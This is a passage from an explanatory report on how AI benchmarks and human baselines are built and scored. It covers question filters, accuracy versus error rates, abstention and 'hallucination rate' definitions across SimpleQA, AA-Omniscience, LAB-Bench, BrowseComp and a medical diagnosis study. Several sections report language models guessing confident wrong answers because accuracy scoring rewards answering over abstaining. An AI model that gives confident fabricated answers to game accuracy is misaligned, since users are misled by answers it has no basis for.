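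Humanity's Last Exam is closer to the strict filter. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025 with questions from specialists in many fields. Contributors submitted each question through a system that first tested it on several leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers, and the final exam has 2,500 questions. This selection made low scores almost inevitable, and the models of the time scored below 10 percent.

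This kind of filter also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and the question gets through. Suppose the key was wrong in 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, and no model gave the same wrong answer. All 2,100 would make it past the filter, and they would be 16 percent of the 13,000 questions that got through.

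The exam's reviewers could remove such questions, but they didn't have to check a full solution if that would take more than about five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that published studies contradicted the official answers to 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. In the exam makers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disputed about 18 percent of the answers. At either rate, disputed answers would account for a large share of a strong model's remaining errors.

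Models taking the exam also state how confident they are, and in the first results they were very overconfident. Part of this has the same cause as overconfidence about New York and Rome. The filter removed questions the models had answered confidently and correctly, and kept those they had answered confidently but incorrectly. We therefore can't tell from these results how overconfident the same models were on ordinary questions in the same fields.

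Humanity's Last Exam has no human score from people who took the whole test. Each question's writer presumably knew the answer, so the writers together would score close to 100 percent on questions with a correct answer key. Any one of them would probably do very badly outside a narrow specialty. Comparing a model's score with the writers' combined knowledge favors people, since it compares one test-taker with the best of about a thousand on each question. The strongest models of late 2026 get well over half the questions right, which no single person is likely to match.

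### Keeping the questions that people solved

Other benchmarks select questions by how well people answered them. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other specialists in the same field then tried each question, as did three people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in different fields. These non-experts could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

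GPQA's hardest subset, Diamond, has 198 questions. To be included, a question generally needed correct answers from both specialists and wrong answers from at least two of the three non-experts. The subset also includes some questions that one specialist answered wrongly before accepting the question writer's explanation.

The reported scores on the Diamond questions are about 81 percent for specialists and about 22 percent for non-experts. The filter affected both figures. The subset excludes any question that more than one of the three non-experts got right, so their score could not exceed 33 percent. People guessing blindly among four options would normally get 25 percent right, but their recorded score after this filter would be about 17 percent. The non-experts' below-chance score of 22 percent therefore doesn't mean that the web misled them.

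The specialists' figure has the opposite bias, because the makers kept the questions that these specialists had answered well. Some of those right answers will have been lucky. When OpenAI recruited other people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions in 2024, they got about 70 percent right, 11 points below the original specialists. Different recruitment may account for some of the difference, but we would expect a lower score when new people answer questions chosen because others got them right.

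The 70 percent is the better human baseline for GPQA Diamond because it is an average over individuals who had no part in the selection. The filter didn't depend on any model's answers, so it doesn't put particular models at a disadvantage as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam does. It probably helps models somewhat by removing most questions with faulty keys, since specialists are unlikely to agree on a wrong key. The best models passed 90 percent in late 2025, outperforming both groups of specialists.

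Researchers who compare people with models on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019, have to decide which people to count. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. For the second version, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested puzzles on more than 400 members of the public. It kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two tries.

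The foundation reports a score of 100 percent for the human panel. The filter guarantees this score because it discarded every puzzle that the panel as a whole had failed. The average test-taker solved about 60 percent, but that figure is also somewhat inflated because it excludes the puzzles that nearly everyone missed.

Pooling people's results would produce a high score even without the filter. If nine people try a puzzle and each has an independent 60 percent chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.6 percent. Real chances vary from puzzle to puzzle, but the effect is still large. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues reported tests of 1,729 people on the first version of ARC-AGI. People averaged 64 percent on its public evaluation set, but 790 of the 800 puzzles in the training and evaluation sets together were each solved by at least one person.

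Models would get the same advantage as the panel if researchers counted a puzzle as solved whenever any two of nine models had solved it. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, on its own, scored about 85 percent on the second version, compared with about 60 percent for the average person and 100 percent for the panel.

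## Benchmarks that count wrong answers and abstentions separately

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both report *accuracy*, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The remainder mixes wrong answers with abstentions, so a reader can't work out the error rate on either benchmark from accuracy alone. A model with 40 percent accuracy may have got 60 percent of the questions wrong, or got 5 percent wrong and declined to answer the other 55 percent.

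Accuracy scoring also rewards a model for answering every question. Suppose a researcher asks for the birthdays of 1,000 people, and the model has not learned any of them. If it guesses, it will get about 3 right and 997 wrong. If it says "I don't know" each time, it will get none right and none wrong, which is a lower accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right and an abstention scores zero.

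Scoring by accuracy amounts to forced report, except that accuracy benchmarks usually omit the instruction to guess that everyone gets in a true forced-report test. A model that declines to answer therefore scores lower than it would have by answering from what it knows.

### Three error rates from one benchmark

OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, show that accuracy alone can hide how often a model answers wrongly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the shares of questions that each model declined, got right and got wrong. The last two rows below are calculated from those figures.

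| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Error per question asked | 26% | 75% |
| Error per answer given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't right | 33% | 99% |

The last row shows wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, this is 26 / (26 + 52), or 33 percent.

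The older o4-mini is two points more accurate, but its error rate is higher on all three measures, by 22 points per answer given, 49 per question asked and 66 on the last measure. If a right answer scores 1 point, the two models tie when a wrong answer loses about 0.04 points, and any larger penalty puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. When GPT-5-thinking-mini does answer a question like these, though, its answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

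Researchers have called each of these three rates the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's article uses the term for errors per question asked, FactNet used it for errors per answer given, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for the measure in the last row. A reported hallucination rate can also change for reasons other than the choice of measure. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the launch page first listed a rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The same edit lowered the predecessor's rate from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

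### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear in that text only once, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should make up at least about a fifth of the birthdays it is asked for, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because capitals appear in the text many times.

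Later training could teach the model to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has limited effect because developers choose between versions of a model largely by accuracy. They examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Saying "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points there as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with a factual error or hallucination can earn 5 or 6.

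The confidence ratings that Humanity's Last Exam collects don't measure hallucination either, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The survey shows that the incentive to guess is nearly universal. It is weaker evidence that this incentive causes models to guess, since GPT-5-thinking-mini learned to decline half of the SimpleQA questions while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy.

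### Telling the model how wrong answers count

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. They tested it on all the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9 times the value of a right one. The instructions expressed this penalty as the equivalent reward for abstaining.

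They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table gives scores without and with this check, in points out of 100. With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is accuracy. With a penalty of 1, it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
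|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

When the question didn't state the rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it also eliminated about two-thirds of the errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 28 to 9 percent, calculated by subtracting the penalised scores from the accuracy scores.

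When the question stated the rule, the check helped every model at every penalty. The gains of one or two points at a penalty of zero came from a different method. Declining to answer has no benefit there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

Stating the rule also changed the scores of models that didn't use the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty. Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 2 to 22.

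A second comparison reversed a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on o4-mini and on the cautious model from the earlier table, which they call GPT-5-mini.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, rule unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
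| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate and the two have almost the same error rates. Nearly all of the earlier difference in their error rates came from how willing each model was to answer. One added instruction raised the share of all questions asked that GPT-5-mini answered wrongly from 21 to 77 percent, so each figure describes the model only under the instructions it was given.

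Kalai and colleagues note that people also guess more in exams than in everyday settings. Students know when they are taking an exam and how it will be marked, whereas accuracy benchmarks keep models "always in exam mode". They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use than one with an open rubric.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

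AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, is the best-known benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Models answer from memory, without web search. They are instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong, but they aren't told the penalty.

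Another model then puts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8, the reply "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty is not attempted. A reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers two possible names also counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the two main measures are

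index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

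The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. This is sensible to measure, but many readers will take a "hallucination rate" of 69 percent to mean that 69 percent of the answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the original question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they have not got worse. At the start of November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score (the new name for the index) of 46. But Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate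 of 11 percent. The other figures in the table are calculated from these and the launch results, with partially correct answers grouped with abstentions. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Error per answer given | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1, 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1, 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
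| Grok 4 (launch, 2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (launch, 2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% | 26% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Its hallucination rate is 69 percent, although only about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. The two measures can also rank models differently. Among the older models, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Grok 4, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong because it gave so few right ones.

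The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to half of the questions in its "neither" column and made exactly the same errors as before. Its error per answer given would fall slightly, from 24 to 23 percent. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69 to 81 percent, because the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The change would also lower its score on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index by about a tenth of a point, because the index gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10 percent and the hallucination rate 5 percent.

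Two articles from the education company DeepLearning.AI show how easily the rate is misread. Both report 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* correctly defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, where the question didn't state the rule, the same model's errors made up about 97 percent of the responses that weren't right but only 28 percent of the answers it gave.

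A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. On the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. It isn't among the three models with the best net scores, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

### Whether models decline the right questions

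These measures count abstentions but do not show whether the model would have got the declined questions wrong. GPT-5-mini's two runs on SimpleQA give a rough answer. When the model was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only about 6. About 9 in 10 of the extra answers were therefore wrong, and declining those questions had been sensible.

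If GPT-5-mini's candidate answers were the same both times, then in these runs it volunteered about 73 percent of the right ones and 27 percent of the wrong ones. On the recall test, the Haifa students volunteered roughly 80 percent of their right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones under the moderate penalty. The gap on Higham's signal detection measure is about 1.2 standard deviations for the model and 1.7 for the students, which suggests that the students were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

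This comparison is only suggestive, because the students and the model answered different questions. OpenAI's question writers had discarded questions that its earlier models always got right, and a model would probably have recognised many of those as safe to answer. The students also had money at stake, while the model had no stated penalty.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have withheld more answers that it knew. It declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions when given no scoring rule, and its accuracy rose by 9 points when it was told that wrong answers would not be penalized. Apparently, it would have answered at least a quarter of the declined questions correctly, assuming that the instruction affected only whether it answered.

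Abstentions can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In Moon's tests, small models declined to answer far more often when the prompt included a line permitting the reply "I abstain". The added line can't have reduced the models' knowledge that much, so a benchmark that offers this option may be measuring their response to it as well as their lack of knowledge.

Research on the internal workings of models suggests one reason why abstention and ignorance don't always coincide. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question. They found that declining was the default and that recognising a familiar name switched it off. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (a made-up name) plays, the model declined to answer. When they asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper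 that he didn't write. It recognised his name but apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. By strengthening the internal signal for familiarity, the researchers could make the model invent a sport for Batkin too.

If other models work in a similar way, a test of invented names would overstate how well they recognise their own ignorance. PhantomBench, a 2026 benchmark, uses questions about things that don't exist. Every substantive answer to such a question is wrong, as with the fictitious Public Affairs Act in the Cincinnati survey, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. A researcher has to include questions about equally obscure real things to tell whether a model recognises what it doesn't know or just declines indiscriminately. Questions about little-known details of famous people would test the harder case of an unfamiliar fact about a familiar subject.

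More capable models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, covers 20 datasets and includes many questions that are unanswerable because they leave out essential information or rest on a false premise. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining such questions, by 24 percent on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example of how limited knowledge can help. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

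### What a comparison with people would need

Jackson and colleagues give no human scores for AA-Omniscience, and the measures above would be hard to interpret if a person took the whole test. A pharmacist, for example, might decline 2,850 of the 3,000 questions in version 1.1 and get 90 right and 60 wrong.

| | Right | Error per question asked | Error per answer given | "Hallucination rate" | Net score |
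|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist (invented) | 3% | 2% | 40% | 2% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |

Both figures are correct, so a writer could quote the 2 percent to argue that people hallucinate less than models, or the 40 percent to argue that they hallucinate more. A fair comparison has to use the same denominator for people and models. The simplest way to allow for that is to publish the numbers of right, wrong, partially right and declined responses, so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

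The pharmacist and the model also need the same instructions and the same penalty. If the model's prompt recommends admitting ignorance, the pharmacist should read that sentence too. If a wrong answer loses one point, both should be told before they start. Their incentives will still differ, since a pharmacist may care about looking foolish and a model's response to a stated penalty depends on its training. A second round in which both must guess would show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from willingness to answer. The marker must also score hedged replies the same way for both. For example, "I don't know, but it might be Goldman or Ginet" can't count as an abstention for a model but a wrong answer for a person.

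Even then, the pharmacist's error per answer would be based on 150 answers, most of them presumably about medicines, while the model's would be based on about 2,700 answers across 42 topics. Comparing them only on questions about medicines would be fairer, but the result would apply only to questions of that kind.

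## Experts and models given the same questions

Researchers have tested biologists, doctors and web searchers on the same questions as models. This removes one source of bias, but the people worked under different conditions. Some could decline a question, some answered only questions from their own specialty, and others had to work without the references and colleagues they would normally consult.

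### Biologists who could decline

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared biologists with PaperQA2, a FutureHouse system that searches scientific papers and answers questions from them. PaperQA2 is old by now, but the study is still useful because readers can calculate both error rates for each side from its figures.

The test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about findings that appear in the main text of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science took quizzes of 20 questions. They had up to a week for each quiz and could use any online tool except AI assistants, although the researchers could not enforce the ban on AI. Both the participants and PaperQA2 could answer "insufficient information".

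The study gives accuracy over all questions and *precision*, the share of given answers that are right. Dividing accuracy by precision gives coverage, from which the error rates can be calculated. These error rates are approximate, partly because "insufficient information" was the right answer to some questions.

| | Right | Coverage | Error per question asked | Error per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
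| Biologists | 68% | 92% | 24% | 26% |
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 77% | 11% | 15% |

PaperQA2 and the biologists got about the same share of questions right, but PaperQA2 made only about half as many errors on either measure. In *PaperQA2*, FutureHouse's announcement of the system, Rodriques (2024) claimed "higher accuracy" than researchers with doctorates. The study itself found a significant advantage for PaperQA2 only in precision, and the biologists' accuracy was slightly higher.

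The biologists also had more reason to guess. They earned $3 to $6 for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each right answer that grew with their overall score. Wrong answers carried no direct penalty. PaperQA2 was instructed to reply "I cannot answer" when the evidence was insufficient. The two sides therefore had different thresholds for answering, which could explain much of the difference in coverage.

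The fact that PaperQA2 answered fewer questions probably doesn't explain all of the difference in errors. To match the biologists' coverage, it would have had to answer another 14 percent of the questions. Its error rate would have risen to theirs only if it got as few as about 12 percent of those extra answers right, roughly what blind guessing achieves with eight options.

PaperQA2's lead was smaller on new questions, however. The researchers had used the first 147 questions to guide its design, and wrote the other 101 after making most of the engineering changes. With GPT-4 Turbo as the underlying model, accuracy was about 64 percent on both sets, but the error rate per answer doubled from 9 percent on the old questions to 18 percent on the new ones. It rose by about as much with each of two other underlying models. The researchers concluded from the accuracy figures that the design worked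 equally well on unseen questions. They did not account for the rise in errors, although the margins of uncertainty on the new questions are wide.

The study also includes a rare case of leaked answers helping people. In a third round of quizzes, some biologists scored above 90 percent on questions where earlier participants had averaged 66 percent. Websites had copied part of the test from a public repository, so a Google search returned the answers. PaperQA2 didn't use Google, and its score was unaffected. The researchers excluded the compromised answers.

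In a second comparison, FutureHouse used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes that already had substantial Wikipedia articles. Experts then checked 375 statements without knowing whether each came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia. The cited source did not support 13.5 percent of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. This comparison is closer to ordinary speech than a quiz is, because both sides chose what to say instead of answering set questions. For the same reason, it gives no error rate per question. The experts checked whether the citation supported each statement, so some of the failures were true statements with the wrong reference.

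### Four more biology tests

LitQA2 is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests published in 2024. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which introduces a literature search tool for AI systems, reports expert and model results on four other parts of the collection. Each cell below gives the error rate per question asked, then per answer given, calculated from those results.

| | Experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 |
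|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information in databases | 12% / 14% | 13% / 49% | 37% / 50% |
| Planning molecular cloning | 22% / 27% | 24% / 46% | 49% / 53% |
| Working with biological sequences | 13% / 15% | 25% / 32% | 33% / 38% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 12% / 13% | 25% / 34% | 24% / 26% |

The experts had the lower error rate on every part and on both measures, but the size of their lead depends on the measure. On the database questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost as few errors per question asked as the experts did, but only because it answered a quarter of the questions. About half of its answers were wrong, compared with one in seven of the experts'.

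The measure also affects which model looks better. GPT-5.4 got more questions right than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all four parts. But it answered far more questions, and on three parts it made more errors per question asked.

The models in this table could not consult outside sources, which matters a great deal for questions about the contents of a database. On a version of LitQA2 without answer options, GPT-5.4 answered all 91 questions from memory and got 82 percent wrong. With web search, it answered 92 percent of the questions, and 24 percent of its answers were wrong. Comparing the 82 percent error rate with the biologists' 26 percent would mostly measure the effect of giving the biologists a week to consult the literature.

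Better tools don't necessarily lower every error rate. When GPT-5.4 could use the new search tool on the four LAB-Bench parts, its average accuracy rose from 50.5 to 54.6 percent, while the share of its answers that were right stayed at 58.3 percent. Because it answered more questions, the share of all questions it answered incorrectly rose from about 35 to 38 percent. The second set of results covers only the public four-fifths of the questions, so small differences may not mean much.

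### Searchers who could give up

OpenAI's BrowseComp, published in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Its human testers could give up on a question after two hours. Several research groups have since run similar tests with people and newer models.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) repeated the human test with other people, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. It also tested them on 335 new questions, each of which depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. In *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six people each tried 100 recent questions, with a limit of two hours per question. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave 60 questions about Korean subjects to four native speakers. Each question went to one person, who had 30 minutes and could leave it blank.

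| | People: right | People: wrong | People: no answer | Models: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, repeated | 30% | not separated | not separated | 51–77% |
| LiveBrowseComp | 31% | not separated | not separated | 28–43% |
| EvoBrowseComp | 22% | none listed | 78% | 46% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| K-BrowseComp, 60 questions | 15% | 12% | 73% | 43% (GPT-5.5) |

All 11 models in the first row got more questions right than the people did. On the new questions, three of the same 11 models did worse than people. The human score hardly changed between the two sets, so the new questions don't seem to be much harder to research. The models lost the advantage they had on BrowseComp, where they could answer many of the questions from memory. MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions without search tools when it had four tries. No model could answer more than 2 percent of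 the new questions from memory.

The new questions may also be unusually hard for people. Before finishing the set, the researchers gave each question to three people and dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. This biases the comparison against people, just as removing the questions a model gets right biases it against the model.

EvoBrowseComp has a filter that probably raises models' scores. Six models each answered every candidate question three times. If more than 80 percent of those 18 answers were the same wrong answer, the researchers assumed that the question had more than one valid answer and discarded it. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous questions, but it also removes clear questions on which models share a mistaken belief. A similar filter applied to people's answers could remove the question of whether New York or Rome is farther north, because many people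 wrongly choose New York.

Only K-BrowseComp records how often people were wrong. The four Korean speakers answered 16 of the 60 questions, 9 correctly and 7 incorrectly, and left the other 44 blank. They were wrong on 12 percent of all the questions and 44 percent of those they answered. GPT-5.5 got 26 questions right, almost three times as many, but Lee and colleagues do not say how many of its other 34 responses were errors and how many were abstentions.

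If GPT-5.5 attempted every question, it got 34 of them wrong, or 57 percent, which is a higher error rate than the experts had, both per answer given and per question asked. Its error rate per answer would be lower than theirs only if it declined at least 14 of those 34 questions, and its error rate per question asked would match theirs only if it declined at least 27. The model answered more questions correctly than the experts in this test, but the published counts don't show who gave fewer wrong answers.

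GPT-5.5 outscored the Korean speakers by much more on the 30 questions written by people than on the 30 written by a model. On the human-written questions, GPT-5.5 got 15 right and the Korean speakers got 1. For the model-written questions, the researchers had kept only those that two other models failed, and GPT-5.5 got 11 right and the Korean speakers got 8. A filter that selects for models' weaknesses would be expected to narrow the gap in this way, though with 30 questions in each half, chance could account for part of the difference.

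Time limits can have an even larger effect. *VeriWeb* (2025), a set of long web research tasks, assumes that people would score close to 100 percent without a limit, because people wrote the reference answers in sessions of one to two hours. When people had 12 minutes per task, roughly what some AI agents needed, they completed none of the tasks. The first figure is an assumption based on comparing people with answers that people wrote, and the second reflects speed more than reliability. Neither figure measures how often a person with a reasonable amount of time would submit a wrong answer.

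### Questions fitted to each expert

A virologist who studies influenza may know little about viruses that infect insects, so a test covering all of virology would include many questions that nobody would normally ask that person. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) therefore gives each expert questions from their own specialties and scores models on the same questions. The test covers practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed.

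The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the other 107, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This is low for people answering within their own specialties and suggests that even they can't solve most of these problems from what they know or can quickly find. But the score doesn't give an error rate, because the other 78.9 percent may include unanswered questions.

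When experts answer only the questions in their own field, each expert should be compared with the model on those same questions. Suppose a test has 20 questions about human viruses and 80 about insect viruses. A model gets 40 percent of the human virus questions right and 20 percent of the insect virus questions. Ten experts take only the questions in their own field. Nine study human viruses and score 30 percent, and the tenth studies insect viruses and scores 25 percent.

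The model outscored nine of the ten experts on the questions each one answered, even though its score on the whole test was 24 percent and the experts' average was 29.5 percent. Comparing those two figures is misleading because the whole-test score gives most weight to insect viruses, while the experts' average gives most weight to human ones. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids this problem by scoring the model separately on each expert's questions.

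The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has the same problem. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that reports its human results, puts the median expert score below 31 percent, again on questions tailored to each person. A model that scores 31 percent on the full test has passed a useful reference point, but it hasn't necessarily beaten half of the experts on their own questions. Some experts may also have had easier questions than others.

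Matching questions to people's expertise favours them compared with a test on random questions from the whole pool. For many purposes this is appropriate, since a laboratory with a failed influenza experiment would ask an influenza specialist. But the result doesn't measure how that specialist would do on insect viruses, where the model might be much further ahead.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biological tasks that involve programming, instead matched people to the tasks through recruitment. Participants needed a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience, and two years of Python programming experience. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished, so someone who was stuck had a reason to submit something. The researchers checked for AI use by reviewing screenshots and comparing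 the submissions with models' answers.

The models in that test declined for a different reason. Developers train many models to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, so such a refusal is weak evidence of what the model knows. The researchers corrected the models' scores for refusals and marked a result as low-confidence if the model had refused at least half of its runs. This is reasonable for measuring capability, but if a model refuses nine runs in ten, the remaining runs provide very little evidence of how it would have done on the others, and the tasks it attempts may not be typical.

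### Doctors without references or colleagues

In June 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with a short description of the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model supplies the results from the case report, and a second model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the published one.

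Microsoft's system, which has a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of the cases correctly when it ran on OpenAI's o3. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain, with 5 to 20 years of experience, averaged 20 percent on a set of recent cases. Many news reports repeated Microsoft's conclusion that its system was more than four times as accurate as the doctors.

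The doctors were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines, textbooks, AI tools or colleagues. Critics objected that a generalist with such a patient would look things up and then refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors couldn't make referrals in the session, so one who would have said "this needs a haematologist" had to name a disease instead. An 80 percent error rate under these conditions is close to a forced-report score on questions that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist.

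Microsoft acknowledged in its announcement that doctors normally have such help, but said that withholding it allowed a fair comparison with raw human performance. Nori and colleagues also asked whether the system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists, since no single doctor has the range of knowledge these cases require. Microsoft's reason for withholding help is a good defence of the test as a measure of what one doctor can work out alone, but it doesn't support a claim that the system makes fewer errors than medical practice, which includes referrals.

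The cases were also far from typical, because the journal publishes instructive cases, often of rare diseases or of common ones that look like something else. The test included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

The result may have little bearing on everyday error. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom one is as difficult as a published case, and misdiagnoses 5 percent of the other 999. If the doctor has an 80 percent chance of misdiagnosing the difficult case, that patient accounts for less than one of about 51 expected errors. Replacing the doctor with a system that has a 14.5 percent chance of error on the difficult case would prevent about two-thirds of an error on average. But if the system were one percentage point worse on ordinary patients, it would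 make about ten additional errors. The Microsoft study contains no ordinary patients, so it can't show whether the system would be better or worse on them.

### Confidence before and after the same tasks

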